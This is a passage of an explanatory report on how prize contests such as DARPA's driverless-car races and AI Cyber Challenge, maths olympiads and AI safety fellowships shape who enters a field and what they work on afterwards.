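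The contests built on decades of earlier work, so it is too strong to say they created the field. General Motors showed a concept for automated roads at the 1939 World's Fair. In the 1980s and 1990s, Ernst Dickmanns built vision systems for vehicles, and Carnegie Mellon researchers used neural networks to steer them. By 1997, vehicles with an early radar system and a learned steering program could drive thousands of miles. DARPA had paid for work on a driverless land vehicle from 1984. Older programmes like these built up the university groups that won the races, and some of the winners had doctorates before the first race.

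Turning the technology into a product took many more years after the races. Urmson said in 2010 that it was too soon to know how Google's technology would reach the market. By 2014 its cars had driven more than 700,000 miles, and Google still had nothing to sell. The project, by then called Waymo, did not open a driverless service to the general public until 2020, 13 years after the Urban Challenge. A private company paid for the work during those years. DARPA's total budget for the three races was about $46 million, which would not have kept a commercial project going for long.

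The races probably brought the self-driving car industry forward by a few years and strongly influenced who led it. Google might have started a car project without them, since it had the money and an interest in maps, but it would have had more trouble deciding whom to hire.

The contests were less successful at DARPA's original purpose, which was to help the armed forces make a third of their ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. The armed forces came nowhere near that target, although Oshkosh put technology from its race vehicle into a military cargo truck and demonstrated it to the Army in January 2006.

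### Robots for disasters and caves

DARPA's later robot contests relied much more on money and equipment supplied in advance. The ledger lists DARPA's total budget for each contest, and the table compares those budgets with the prizes paid.

| Contest | Prizes paid | DARPA's total budget | Prizes as a share of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desert races, 2004 and 2005 | $2.0 million | $21.0 million | 10 percent |
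| Urban Challenge, 2007 | $3.5 million | $25.2 million | 14 percent |
| Robotics Challenge, 2012–2015 | $3.5 million | $91.6 million | 4 percent |
| Subterranean Challenge, 2018–2021 | about $7.5 million | $82.3 million | 9 percent |

The Robotics Challenge was a contest for robots that could work in a disaster area, for example by climbing a ladder, closing a valve or driving a vehicle. DARPA paid some teams to build a robot and others to write software, and let others enter at their own expense. In 2012 most of the software teams received about $125,000 each, while several of the robot builders received between $500,000 and $1.8 million. DARPA also gave $2 million to a non-profit foundation for a simulator and hired Boston Dynamics to build humanoid robots called Atlas. The teams that did best in a simulated round got an Atlas to use.

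Teams could earn the use of an Atlas robot, which greatly reduced the cost of entry for people who could program but had no robot. A team from Worcester Polytechnic Institute entered without development money, earned the use of an Atlas and tied for sixth place in the December 2013 trials. Working with Carnegie Mellon, it then came seventh in the final.

Free hardware didn't bring in many outsiders, though. Nearly all of the roughly two dozen finalists were university laboratories, research institutes or technology companies, and about half came from outside the United States. Mojavaton, a small Colorado team whose vehicle had driven 23 miles in the 2005 desert race, entered at its own expense and scored no points in the trials. KAIST, a leading South Korean technical university, entered the final without DARPA development money and won.

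SCHAFT, a Japanese company, scored 27 of a possible 32 points in the trials, seven more than any other team, but never reached the final. Google had bought the company, and SCHAFT gave up its DARPA funding, which freed money for other teams. Google then withdrew SCHAFT from the contest, and Google's parent company closed the company in 2018.

In the Subterranean Challenge, robots had to explore and map tunnels, an unfinished nuclear power plant and caves. DARPA again funded some teams and let others enter at their own expense, and a separate contest in a simulator was open to people without robots. Teams came from 11 countries and included 20 universities. The winning team used existing four-legged robots and beat an Australian government research agency on a tie-break.

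Much less is known about what these entrants did next. Ali Agha, who led the team from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, later founded Field AI, which makes software for robots. Many of the others already had jobs in robotics laboratories that didn't depend on the contest, and they may have stayed in them. That would count as persistence, but little of it would be due to the contest.

### Who chose the work afterwards

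The vehicle races did very well at getting people to work on driverless vehicles, which Urmson and many others were still doing a decade later, but badly at getting them to work on military ones. Whether the races steered people successfully therefore depends on how broadly the problem is defined. The entrants had never fully shared the military aim. Stanford's team wrote in its technical paper for the 2005 race that it hoped to make driving safer, and Urmson told Google's student blog that he wanted to keep his 11-year-old son from having to get a driver's licence. Google let them work on civilian cars with more money than DARPA was spending, so they could take the job without switching to a different problem.

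The same skills would have been useful in army convoys, and the government could have tried to keep more of these engineers. But its prizes ended with the race in November 2007, and Google was hiring within two years. Private employers then decided which vehicles the engineers built and how long each project lasted.

Carnegie Mellon had a similar experience with Uber. The university stood to lose millions of dollars because some of the scientists who left for Uber had been named on federal research grants, according to the Tribune-Review's *Carnegie Mellon not worried as Uber hires away 40 from robotics center*. Fortune's *One Year After Announcing Pact, the Uber-Carnegie Mellon Partnership Is Stalled* (2016) reported that, more than a year after the partnership began, the two had not worked on any projects together.

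A public contest makes good people easier for other employers to find, so keeping them costs more. If a sponsor wants its finalists to keep working on AI safety, it should probably have jobs or grants ready for them by the day of the final.

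## Whom did DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge draw in, and what did they do next?

The AI Cyber Challenge mostly drew people who already worked on software security. Many of them worked very hard on it for two years. Most of those whose later careers are on record still look for flaws in software, though several now do it for Microsoft.

### The hackers who came back

DARPA had run a similar contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge, from 2014 to 2016. Teams built software that could find, exploit and repair flaws on its own in simplified programs, which ran on a computer platform that existed only for the contest. *ATLANTIS* (2025), a technical paper by the team that won the AI Cyber Challenge, contrasts these programs with the real open-source software used in the later contest, the kind that health care and energy systems depend on.

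Some competitors returned nearly a decade after DARPA's 2016 contest. Tyler Nighswander, who competed for the security company Theori, said in DARPA's podcast episode *AIxCC* (2025) that he had been on the team that won in 2016. Shellphish, a hacking team formed in 2005, came third that year and won $750,000, according to Purdue University (2024). Giovanni Vigna, the team's adviser, told UC Santa Barbara that its new system was a natural evolution of the old one.

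The first contest explains little of this persistence. Shellphish had been entering hacking competitions for nine years before the Cyber Grand Challenge began, and many of its members had university posts that continued between contests. The new system also drew on other public money. Vigna, who directs the ACTION Institute, a $20 million research collaboration, has called the system a direct application of the institute's research.

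### Seven million dollars before the first round

DARPA announced the AI Cyber Challenge in August 2023. Small firms could submit a written concept and compete for $1 million to develop it. A panel of government experts scored the concepts on feasibility, technical soundness, plans for releasing the code and the quality of the submission. DARPA (2024) named seven winners the following March and moved the unsuccessful applicants into the open competition, which offered no money until the semifinal.

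Two of the small-business winners, Shellphish and 42-b3yond-6ug, were university teams that had entered through companies, Shellphish Support Syndicate and Net Shield LLC respectively.

Four of the seven winners reached the final: those two, plus Trail of Bits and Lacrosse. The semifinal had 42 teams, so if all seven winners took part, 57 percent of them qualified, against 9 percent of the rest. The money probably helped, but DARPA had picked these teams because their plans looked good, and at least two of them already had strong records. Seven awards are also too few to isolate the money's effect by comparing applicants just above and just below the cutoff, as economists did for SBIR.

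*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the whole contest, classifies the finalists by background. The table combines its classification and scores with the prizes each team won at every stage.

| Team, in order of finish | Background | Small-business award | Total prize money | Points in the final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | Mixed | No | $6.0 million | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | Industry | Yes | $6.0 million | 219.4 |
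| Theori | Industry | No | $3.5 million | 210.7 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | Academic | No | $2.0 million | 153.7 |
| Shellphish | Academic | Yes | $3.0 million | 135.9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | Academic | Yes | $3.0 million | 105.0 |
| Lacrosse | Industry | Yes | $3.0 million | 9.6 |

Three of the four early winners finished in the bottom three places, which suggests that a written concept is a poor guide to who will build the best system. The panel may never have read the winning team's plan, because Team Atlanta included a Samsung laboratory and presumably couldn't have applied as a small business. The results don't show that the award harmed the early winners, since a team that qualified without the $1 million had to be unusually good.

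The seven finalists won $26.5 million of the $29.5 million in prize money. Three small-business winners that did not reach the final received $1 million each, and the other semifinal teams, about 32 of them, won nothing.

### Security people who learned to use AI

None of the seven finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge came from outside software security, and none was an obvious equivalent to the insurance company that entered the desert races.

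Team Atlanta had 46 researchers, from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, KAIST and POSTECH. Its leader, Taesoo Kim, a Georgia Tech professor and a vice president of Samsung Research, said that everyone on the team was "originally from Georgia Tech in one way or another", according to Georgia Tech's *All In for AI Cyber Challenge Finals in Las Vegas*. Theori's team, by Nighswander's account, consisted largely of people who play capture-the-flag, a kind of hacking competition. Trail of Bits is a security firm founded in 2012, and NYU Tandon's *Alum-run cybersecurity company Trail of Bits wins big* describes its founder as a long-time organiser of such competitions. Shellphish's 25 members came from Arizona State, UC Santa Barbara and Purdue, according to ASU News' *Jackpot! ASU hackers win $2M at Vegas AI competition* (2024).

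A few individuals may have moved further. Woonsun Song of Team Atlanta had once worked at a cryptocurrency start-up but by 2023 was a graduate student doing research with Kim. In *DARPA AIxCC Winner!*, Park (2025), who led the POSTECH group, names one student from the university's computer science department and one from its AI department. DARPA describes Theori's team as a mix of AI researchers and security professionals. The 35 teams that lost in the semifinal may have included more newcomers, but their members are much harder to trace.

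The contest seems to have changed entrants' methods more than their field. Kathleen Fisher, who ran DARPA's information office, said on the podcast that they were fairly sceptical at first and expected traditional program analysis to win. By the final, all seven systems used language models, and Fuzzing Brain had used AI to write more than 90 percent of its code. In the NIH studies' terms, the entrants moved to a neighbouring topic, which is the cheapest kind of move to bring about.

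The contest may not have caused even that. Security researchers in general were taking up language models between 2023 and 2025, and nobody has compared the entrants with similar people who didn't enter. Michael Brown, one of Trail of Bits' leading engineers, had already been applying machine learning to security for about seven years.

The work counts as AI security in the sense of using AI to protect other software. It didn't require anyone to protect AI systems from attack or study how they behave.

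### What the students gave up

The best evidence of what the contest displaced is still the blog post by lkmidas, whose team, 42-b3yond-6ug, dropped coursework, research projects and capture-the-flag contests. For some people on one finalist team, then, the contest replaced other work rather than adding to it. The account is more credible because lkmidas wrote it about 12 hours before the results, so neither winning nor losing had coloured it, and because students don't usually gain by announcing that they neglected their courses.

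The post can't prove much about anyone else. lkmidas was a core member of a team that had already won $3 million, while a student whose team went out in the semifinal may have been back in class that autumn. The post also doesn't identify the research projects. If they were about software security, the field gained less than the hours suggest, because people were moving from one security project to another. People who play capture-the-flag contests also practise many of the same skills.

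Kim's recollections support the claim about effort. In Microsoft's interview *From research to reality*, Kim said the two years were harder work than anything else in Kim's career. On the podcast, Kim described finding a serious bug in the team's own system six hours before the deadline and fixing it at five in the morning.

Some of the entrants' effort went to waste when DARPA changed the task. lkmidas, a member of the team 42-b3yond-6ug, spent the first year preparing to find flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The team was the only one to find a planted flaw there in the semifinal, but DARPA then dropped the kernel from the final. The team also lost days to smaller rule changes, time for which a contractor could have billed.

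### Reliability over ingenuity

In the final, the seven systems ran unattended for about 143 hours on 53 software projects in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. Together they found 54 and repaired 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025).

Zhang and colleagues examined the teams' code and the contest's database, and questioned all the finalists and the organisers. The group has its own ties to the contest, since it includes Kim and people from SIFT, the firm behind Lacrosse, and from Kudu Dynamics, which helped organise it. Even so, their most striking result doesn't flatter any of them.

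To gauge how hard the planted flaws were to find and fix, they tried some basic techniques. The first was fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of altered inputs until one makes it crash. An off-the-shelf fuzzer found 34 of the 63 flaws in three runs of up to six hours each. For repairs, they gave two simple AI agents an input that triggered each flaw and asked for a fix. A minimal agent for repairing security flaws fixed 31, and Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding tool, fixed 33. Two reviewers checked the repairs by hand, since a patch can pass every automatic test and still be wrong.

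Techniques that any of the finalists could have used worked on about half the planted flaws. The test conditions were easier than the contest, because the researchers pointed the fuzzer at the right part of each program and gave the agents a working crash. Even so, they conclude that a system that applied these basic techniques reliably under contest conditions would have ranked in the top three.

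The finalists found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed, including some that only a properly structured PDF or spreadsheet could trigger. Random changes to a file rarely produce that structure, but a language model can read the program's code and work out what kind of file it accepts. The teams also repaired 16 flaws that neither simple agent could.

Reliability decided the ranking. The final ran in seven phases, and Trail of Bits' system showed no activity after the third, and Theori's showed none after the fourth. Team Atlanta's system kept running and built up most of its lead while its closest rivals were down. Lacrosse's system produced more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw, ran out of computing resources and crashed.

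Teams also lost points for incorrect submissions. Theori had more points than Trail of Bits before penalties, but lost 16.3 and finished 8.7 points behind, in third place. The second-place prize was $1.5 million larger.

42-b3yond-6ug scored more points for finding flaws than any team except Team Atlanta, but finished sixth because of a bug in the part of its system that submitted patches. The team had put stability above everything else, but lkmidas wrote before the results that it had added the patch submitter very late, in response to a late ruling on duplicates, and that testing the submitter was a nightmare. If the team had matched Theori's points for patches and for linking patches to the flaws they fixed, it would have come second and won $3 million.

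The ranking is therefore a fairly poor guide to who had the best ideas, which matters if employers use it in hiring. It better reflects who can keep a large system running for six days, a skill that a company scanning its own code every night may value more.

### The donated computing

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in credits for their language models, or $50,000 for each finalist. The credits let students experiment on a scale that few university groups could afford. Kim said that Team Atlanta used more than 100 billion tokens, the fragments of text that models process, on a single OpenAI model during the contest.

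Computing budgets didn't limit most teams in the final. Each team had $135,000 to spend on the scored round, and the spending figures in the study by Zhang and colleagues add up to about $356,000 of the $945,000 available to all seven. Five teams used less than a quarter of their model credits. Team Atlanta won and spent the most, about $103,000, but the second-biggest spender, Fuzzing Brain, came fourth, and Trail of Bits came second after spending about $40,000.

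### Eighteen real flaws or twenty-five?

Because the contest used real software, the systems could also find flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA announced in August 2025 that the systems had found 18 such flaws, six in C programs and 12 in Java, and had supplied 11 repairs. Zhang and colleagues count 25 flaws in ten projects, ten in C and 15 in Java, with 12 repaired.

Neither DARPA nor the researchers explain the difference. The likeliest explanation is that later checking confirmed more flaws, since DARPA announced its results at the final event and the researchers had months to go through the full database. The two may also have used different rules for counting separate flaws. The longer list includes three integer overflows in one small networking program and nine flaws in one Java library for handling PDFs, and a stricter count could have merged some of these.

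DARPA also corrected the number of planted flaws from 70 to 63. The difference of seven is the same as between 18 and 25, but this looks like a coincidence. If seven planted flaws had turned out to be real, the number of planted flaws that teams had found should have fallen too, but it stayed at 54.

The figure of 25 is probably the better one, but neither is large for two years of work by seven teams. Many of the flaws let an attacker crash a program or exhaust its memory, which is less serious than taking it over. These flaws are still the best evidence from the final that the systems could do useful work, because the organisers had designed the planted ones to be found.

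### Free code that few people could run

Teams had to publish their systems to collect their money, and all seven did so within weeks of the final. Trail of Bits also released a version that runs on a laptop.

More than half a year later, the systems were "largely unusable outside their original teams", according to *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The teams had built them for a cloud setup that the organisers shut down after the final. Team Atlanta's system needs more than 20 cloud machines and can't take on a new project without its original environment. The quote may overstate the problem a little for the other teams, because the same paper credits four teams with a version or a guide for running their systems locally.

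Chin and colleagues, who include Kim, built a common platform that runs on an ordinary machine. They moved Team Atlanta's system onto it and found ten previously unknown flaws in eight open-source projects, three of them serious. The requirement to publish therefore benefited the public somewhat, but only after some of the winners did further work that the prizes didn't pay for.

Every team separately built the same supporting software, such as tools for tracking what the language models cost. Economists criticize contests for this kind of duplication. DARPA could have avoided some of it by supplying a shared platform at the start, leaving the teams more time for research.

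### Ten thousand dollars a flaw

At the results ceremony, DARPA and its health counterpart, ARPA-H, announced another $1.4 million for finalists who used their systems on real software that critical infrastructure relies on. Each team could earn up to $200,000, in steps of $10,000.

By the time the scheme ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the widely used database SQLite, and DARPA had paid out $830,000, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The publication also gives a limit of $10,000 per project, but the total is exactly $10,000 per flaw, so the limit presumably applied to each flaw.

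That is over three times as many real flaws as in the final, for less than 3 percent of the original prize money. This isn't a fair comparison of value, because the earlier money paid to build the systems. But it suggests that once the systems existed, paying per real flaw was a very cheap way to direct them at shared software.

The teams left $570,000 unclaimed. An average payment of about $119,000 a team wouldn't keep many people employed, and for a team of Shellphish's size it comes to less than $5,000 per member. Some members had probably moved on by then. Others may have found the technical part easy but the rest slow, since DARPA reviewed their proposals and tracked how they worked with each project's volunteer maintainers.

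Andrew Carney, who ran the contest for DARPA, told Cybersecurity Dive that the teams kept finding and fixing flaws after the payments stopped. The team 42-b3yond-6ug found some in the Linux kernel, the target that DARPA had dropped from the final, so the first year's work on the kernel may not have been wasted.

Getting infrastructure operators to use the systems has been much harder. Nighswander said Theori had signed agreements with fewer than five. Some operators didn't see how the tools would fit their equipment, some thought their own staff were enough, and others were keen but couldn't get permission. DARPA has introduced teams to operators and briefed industry groups, with mixed results.

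The main exception is a project in which Trail of Bits works with the US Department of Health and Human Services to look for flaws in medical devices. Trail of Bits had to build an entirely new system for this, because device software usually comes in the compiled form that machines run, without the source code that the AI Cyber Challenge had supplied. The earlier Cyber Grand Challenge also used compiled software without source code.

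### Who employs them now

Kim said in the interview that after winning, the team considered which company to join, and that several members then joined Microsoft together. Kim is now a vice president there, on leave from Georgia Tech. The published version of Zhang and colleagues' study lists Microsoft as an employer of three authors, two of whom also list Georgia Tech.

The former Team Atlanta members helped build MDASH, a system that uses more than 100 specialised AI agents to find flaws and debate whether they are real. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* credits the system with helping researchers find 16 new vulnerabilities in Windows, four of them critical. Kim said the AI Cyber Challenge had influenced everything the group did at Microsoft.

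These people are still working on the same technical problem, but the software they protect has changed. DARPA wanted to secure open-source code, which the market neglects because nobody owns it. Microsoft owns Windows and so has a strong reason to pay for its repair. Kim did mention GitHub, where Microsoft hosts a huge amount of other people's code, as one of the attractions, so the public may get some of the benefit. Still, this looks a lot like the case of Google and the roboticists, in which a company hired the winners of a public contest and then chose what they worked on.

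Song founded QED Audit, which checks the security of software for blockchains, the technology behind cryptocurrencies. Tech Square ATL's *QED Audit's DARPA AIxCC Winning Team is Proving Blockchain Can Be Trusted* reports that Song had wanted to start a company since working at the cryptocurrency start-up, and described the contest as the opportunity. Kim advises the firm. Park wrote on the day DARPA announced the winners that the POSTECH group would continue researching trustworthy AI-written repairs.

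Wil Gibbs, a doctoral student on the Shellphish team, and several teammates started a company named after their system, Artiphishell. Artiphishell tries to reproduce each warning from other security scanners, so that engineers can ignore those it can't reproduce. In one test, about 50 of 1,000 warnings turned out to be real. ASU News' *PhD student goes from 'hackademic' to funded founder with cybersecurity solutions* (2026) reports that the company had raised roughly $1.5 million by March 2026 and planned to sell to large businesses.

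Theori turned its system into a commercial product, Xint, and sells evaluations to companies while also working with open-source maintainers. Trail of Bits has mostly stuck to open-source software. Its research director, Trent Brunson, told Cybersecurity Dive that selling its system as a product would fundamentally change the company. Trail of Bits already made money from security work for clients, so it could afford to give the system away, which would have been harder for a group of students with no other business.

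These accounts cover only a handful of people, while Team Atlanta, Shellphish and 42-b3yond-6ug alone had about 86 members. Universities are also more likely to write about graduates who start companies than about finalists who take ordinary jobs in web development. The final was only 16 months ago, so it is too early to tell whether participants will stay in the field.

### Would AI companies have got there anyway?

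Probably, at least for finding flaws, and probably not much later.

In the semifinal in August 2024, Team Atlanta's system found a real flaw in SQLite. Researchers at Project Zero, Google's vulnerability research team, then used their own AI tool to find another. They announced it on 1 November and said Team Atlanta had inspired them, according to Georgia Tech, which presents this as a sign of the team's influence. The team did influence Google, but Google needed less than three months, so it must have had a capable tool nearly ready. The contest seems to have prompted Google to examine SQLite rather than taught it a new technique.

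Claude Code's 33 repairs support the same conclusion. Anthropic built it as a general coding tool, and the researchers ran it on a language model from February 2025, six months before the final. So an AI company had already produced much of the repair ability the contest was trying to encourage, without aiming at the contest's task.

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding serious vulnerabilities that the company initially held it back from general release. Businesses were alarmed, but the former finalists were mostly unfazed. Nighswander called it "very cool" and said that they had been living in that world for a while. If so, the finalists were some months ahead of the AI companies, though hardly more than a year or two.

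The lead also depended on those same companies, because the finalists' systems ran almost entirely on commercial models. DARPA emphasizes that the share of planted flaws that teams found rose from 37 to 86 percent between the two rounds. Nobody can say how much of that improvement came from the teams' ideas, because in the same year the commercial models got better, budgets grew by a factor of hundreds, and DARPA removed the Linux kernel from the targets and adopted a standard format for them.

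Some evidence suggests that the contestants know things the model makers don't. On CyberGym, a test in which AI systems reproduce 1,507 known vulnerabilities, MDASH scored 88 percent in May 2026 using models that anyone could buy, about five points more than the next entry. Georgia Tech's *Professor Kim Leads New Cybersecurity Initiative at Microsoft* reports that a later version scored 96 percent, ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and an OpenAI model, at nearly half the cost. The skill seems to lie in organising the models' work and checking their results, which also decided the final.

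The contest's emphasis on repair is probably the best argument that it produced work that wouldn't have happened otherwise. A company promoting a new model gets attention for the flaws it finds, but someone else usually has to fix them. Chin and colleagues describe how the volunteers behind curl, a data-transfer tool, stopped paying rewards for reported flaws after AI-written reports overwhelmed them. The maintainers of FFmpeg, which handles video, complained that Google sent valid reports without fixes.

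From the beginning, DARPA had rewarded repairing flaws more than finding them. A correct repair earned up to six points (lkmidas remembered five), while proving that a flaw existed earned two. The finalists also had to check their repairs automatically. Carney says this ability takes up much of the conversation with infrastructure operators, who often can't easily test a patch on their own equipment. AI companies would presumably have worked on repair eventually, but they had less reason to start with it.

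## Do competitions lead people into AI laboratories, and onto which problems?

AI laboratories hire people who have done well in contests, but nobody seems to have counted how many of them work on safety and how many on making models more capable. There are published figures on safety work for some training programmes, including paid fellowships in AI safety research. Most fellows who answer surveys still work on safety, but in the best-documented survey more than half of the alumni didn't answer.

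### Why employers look at scoreboards

Contest results are public, open to people without degrees, and hard to fake, at least when the organisers watch people work. Google and Microsoft both hired people who had done well in DARPA's contests. Security Boulevard's *The Death of the CTF* (2026) describes capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into deliberately vulnerable software to find hidden text, as both training grounds and hiring filters.

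Economists call a result like this a signal. It works if

c₁ < B < c₂

where B is what a good result adds to a person's later income, c₁ is what the result costs a strong candidate in time and effort, and c₂ is what it costs a weak one. If a strong programmer needs 200 hours of practice to place well and a weak one needs 5,000, probably only the strong one will bother. An employer can then trust the result without testing anyone.

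Contest results don't measure much of what research requires. Contest problems have known answers, and contestants often have only hours to find them. Agarwal and Gaule (2020) point out in *Invisible Geniuses* that mathematical research also involves forming concepts and hypotheses. The gap between contests and research is probably bigger in AI safety, where researchers still disagree about which questions to ask.

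Contests also miss people who never enter. Women have historically made up less than 10 percent of contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to *Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2024). Some countries offer little access to such contests, and preparing for them takes a lot of time.

The biggest limitation of competition results for steering talent is that they do not show what the winner wants to work on. A gold medal in programming is as valuable to a trading firm as to a team that studies deception in language models, and the trading firm may well pay more.

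### Where olympiad medallists go

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six problems each year for teams of up to six school students per country. Agarwal and Gaule traced the mathematical careers of all 4,710 people who took part from 1981 to 2000. About 22 percent earned a doctorate in mathematics. Each extra point, out of a possible 42, was associated with a one percentage point higher chance of a doctorate, and points on the hardest problems best predicted later success.

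The medals identify able people, but they may not change what those people do. Agarwal and Gaule compared contestants who had just reached a medal threshold with those who had just missed it, much as Howell did with small-business awards. A higher medal didn't make a doctorate more likely. The years of training could still have an effect, which this comparison can't detect because everyone in it had trained.

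They also looked up the jobs of the 2,272 medallists. Of those from high-income countries, 26 percent worked in academic mathematics, 11 percent elsewhere in academia and 19 percent in industry, while nearly 45 percent had no online profile. They searched before 2020, when AI laboratories were much smaller, and didn't count jobs at those laboratories separately.

*IMO/IOI奖牌得主18000人追踪* (听雨, 2026), an article for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reports that the investor Deedy Das wrote a program to look up 18,000 medallists from the maths, informatics and physics olympiads of the past 25 years. The program found about half of them. Of those it found who had finished studying, 36 percent were in academia, 22 percent worked for software and technology companies and 12 percent worked in finance.

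OpenAI employed 38 of the medallists and Anthropic 15. Their combined 53 is well under 1 percent of those traced, and only slightly more than the 47 at Jane Street, a trading firm. The total for AI laboratories must be higher, because Google was the largest employer and the count doesn't separate its AI researchers from its other employees.

The count has two serious biases. Das found Chinese names very hard to trace, and China has been the most successful country at the maths olympiad. People with successful careers are also easier to find online. A separate search, which 听雨 also describes, covered all 43 members of China's maths teams from 2006 to 2016 and found 20 in academic posts, seven at quantitative trading funds and five at technology companies.

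Industry seems to be taking a growing share of medallists. *Where have the International Math Olympiad Gold Medallists Ended Up?* uses hand-collected data and reports that 75 to 95 percent of gold medallists from the late 1990s went on to a doctorate, compared with 60 to 80 percent of those from the early 2010s. Better jobs in technology and finance are one possible reason. A later post in the series notes that OpenAI was already among the top four recruiters of gold medallists, and by far the newest of them. *Career paths of the International Mathematics Olympiad (IMO) medalists* (2024) found that more than three quarters of medallists' non-academic jobs were in software, economics or finance.

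None of these sources separates safety work from other work. The 38 medallists at OpenAI could include 30 safety researchers or none.

There are anecdotes of olympiad contestants both advancing AI and being concerned about its safety. Alex Wei, who won gold at the informatics olympiad, ran the OpenAI project whose model reached gold-medal standard in maths. Hindustan Times' *Olympiad Man has displaced Davos Man* (2026) reports that OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, a maths silver medallist with a long history in AI safety, to its board. It also reports that two members of Britain's 2017 maths team resigned from Anthropic over the pace of AI progress.

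Jacob Tsimerman is the clearest case of a medallist moving into safety. He won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2003 and 2004 (IMO, 2026) and the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, in July 2026. BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize* reports that he then announced a move from the University of Toronto to OpenAI to work on AI safety.

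A year earlier, Tsimerman had co-written a paper on ways AI could kill most or all of humanity. The olympiad may have helped start his career in mathematics, but concern about AI seems to have led to his move two decades later.

Olympiad data suggest that a safety funder could recruit talented people more cheaply in low-income countries. Agarwal and Gaule found that contestants from these countries went on to publish 34 percent less mathematics than contestants from rich countries with the same score. They propose fellowships to help such people stay in research. A talented graduate with few good offers should cost less to attract than one whom OpenAI and Jane Street are both trying to hire.

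The US government also funds contests for school students. MeriTalk (2026) reports that holders of certain National Science Foundation grants can apply for up to $100,000 more to support teams in the Presidential SI Challenge ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI). Students use AI to solve community or national problems, and the programme is meant to connect them to careers in technology. Applicants must describe their activities, deliverables, budgets and expected student numbers. MeriTalk doesn't mention any plan to track the students afterwards.

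### ImageNet, Kaggle and capture the flag

For the other well-known contests, the only evidence is anecdotal. A famous example comes from the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs had to label photographs using a thousand categories. Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a neural network. Its five best guesses missed the right label for about 15 percent of the images, compared with 26 percent for the runner-up. The three formed a company, DNNresearch, which Google bought in March 2013, mainly to hire the three of them.

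Every entry had faced the same hidden test images, so the result was hard to dismiss. But Hinton had worked on neural networks for decades, and Google would have known of him without the contest. The contest added public proof that the method worked much better than its rivals.

Google put the three to work on making neural networks more capable. Two of them turned to safety about ten years later. In 2023, Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, became co-leader of its team on controlling superhuman AI, and Hinton left Google to speak freely about the dangers. The photo-labelling contest had little to do with either decision.

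Kaggle, which Google has owned since 2017, hosts contests to make the most accurate predictions from a dataset, and awards regular entrants ranks up to grandmaster. George Dahl, another of Hinton's students, led the team that won a drug-discovery contest there in 2012 and later joined Google's AI research group. There seem to be no public figures on how many Kaggle competitors the AI laboratories hire, or for what work. Kaggle rewards people for raising a score on a fixed measure, which is closer to improving a model than to working out what a safety test should measure.

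Capture-the-flag contests lead more naturally into security. *The CTF scene is dead* (2026), a blog post by a former member of a team that consistently placed in the world top ten, describes teammates who perform at the top level in bug bounty programs and speak at professional conferences. A player like that could join a laboratory's security team without learning a new field, but nobody seems to have counted how many have.

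### What happens to people on paid fellowships

MATS is a fellowship that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with experienced mentors. In 2024 it surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 of them (46 percent) replied. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reports that 78 percent of respondents were working on alignment or on control, which means keeping an AI system from doing harm even if its goals are wrong.

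That is about 56 of roughly 157 alumni. The true share would be 36 percent if none of the non-respondents worked on these problems, and 90 percent if all of them did. People who have left a field are presumably less likely to answer a survey about it, so the real figure is probably below 78 percent. Even so, no contest has a comparable figure for the share of its entrants working on safety.

Some alumni go on to work on making models more capable. According to *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, three who had completed the programme chose "AI capabilities" to describe their current work. Two worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, though one of them also did alignment work. The third was helping start-ups intended to improve AI safety. Two of the three replied too late to be included in the main statistics.

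Fellows in the summer of 2023 received $4,800 a month, and 30 percent of alumni in the survey said they would have taken part without pay. The other 70 percent apparently needed at least some money, so a contest that paid only its winners would have lost many of them.

A later survey of MATS alumni, in 2025, drew 123 replies. MATS warns that successful and engaged alumni were more likely to respond. The employment figures are also unclear. The summary says that 50 to 80 percent or more of respondents in each cohort worked at AI safety organisations, while the table gives 83 to 100 percent. The table also puts all 18 respondents from the latest cohort at leading AI laboratories and 94 percent of them at safety organisations, so either the two categories overlap almost completely or the figures contain a mistake.

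When asked how MATS had helped them, alumni mentioned better technical skills 32 times, a stronger CV 30 times, professional connections 24 times and a mentor's reference 21 times. The last three total 75 mentions, more than twice as many as technical skills. A fellowship therefore also works partly as a hiring signal, but it points employers to people who have already chosen safety.

MATS received about 2,200 applications for its summer 2026 programme and made about 120 offers, or one for every 18 applicants. Many of the people it chose would probably have entered the field anyway. Its scoring also favours people whose experience is already close to the topic. For applicants in experimental research, research skill counts for half the total score, and MATS multiplies that half by 0.6 if their experience is distant from the work they want to do, so those applicants can score at most 80 out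 of 100.

That may be a good way to choose people who will write papers within a few months, but it makes the programme less likely to bring in newcomers. MATS could measure its effect by following the applicants who just missed an offer. It already has the rankings this requires, because each mentor or research group ranks its own applicants.

Anthropic runs a similar programme, which began in December 2024 with 10 to 15 people. More than 80 percent of them produced research papers, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* (2026). Anthropic says that applicants don't need a doctorate, published papers or machine learning experience. It also says that over 35 percent of past fellows later joined the company to work full-time on AI safety, and states in a job advertisement that 25 to 50 percent of fellows in earlier cohorts received a full-time offer.

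A company knows whom it has hired, so these figures don't depend on who answered a survey. But they come from a company trying to attract applicants. The numbers are also small, since 35 percent of a cohort of 15 is only about five people. The figures don't show how long the new employees kept working on safety.

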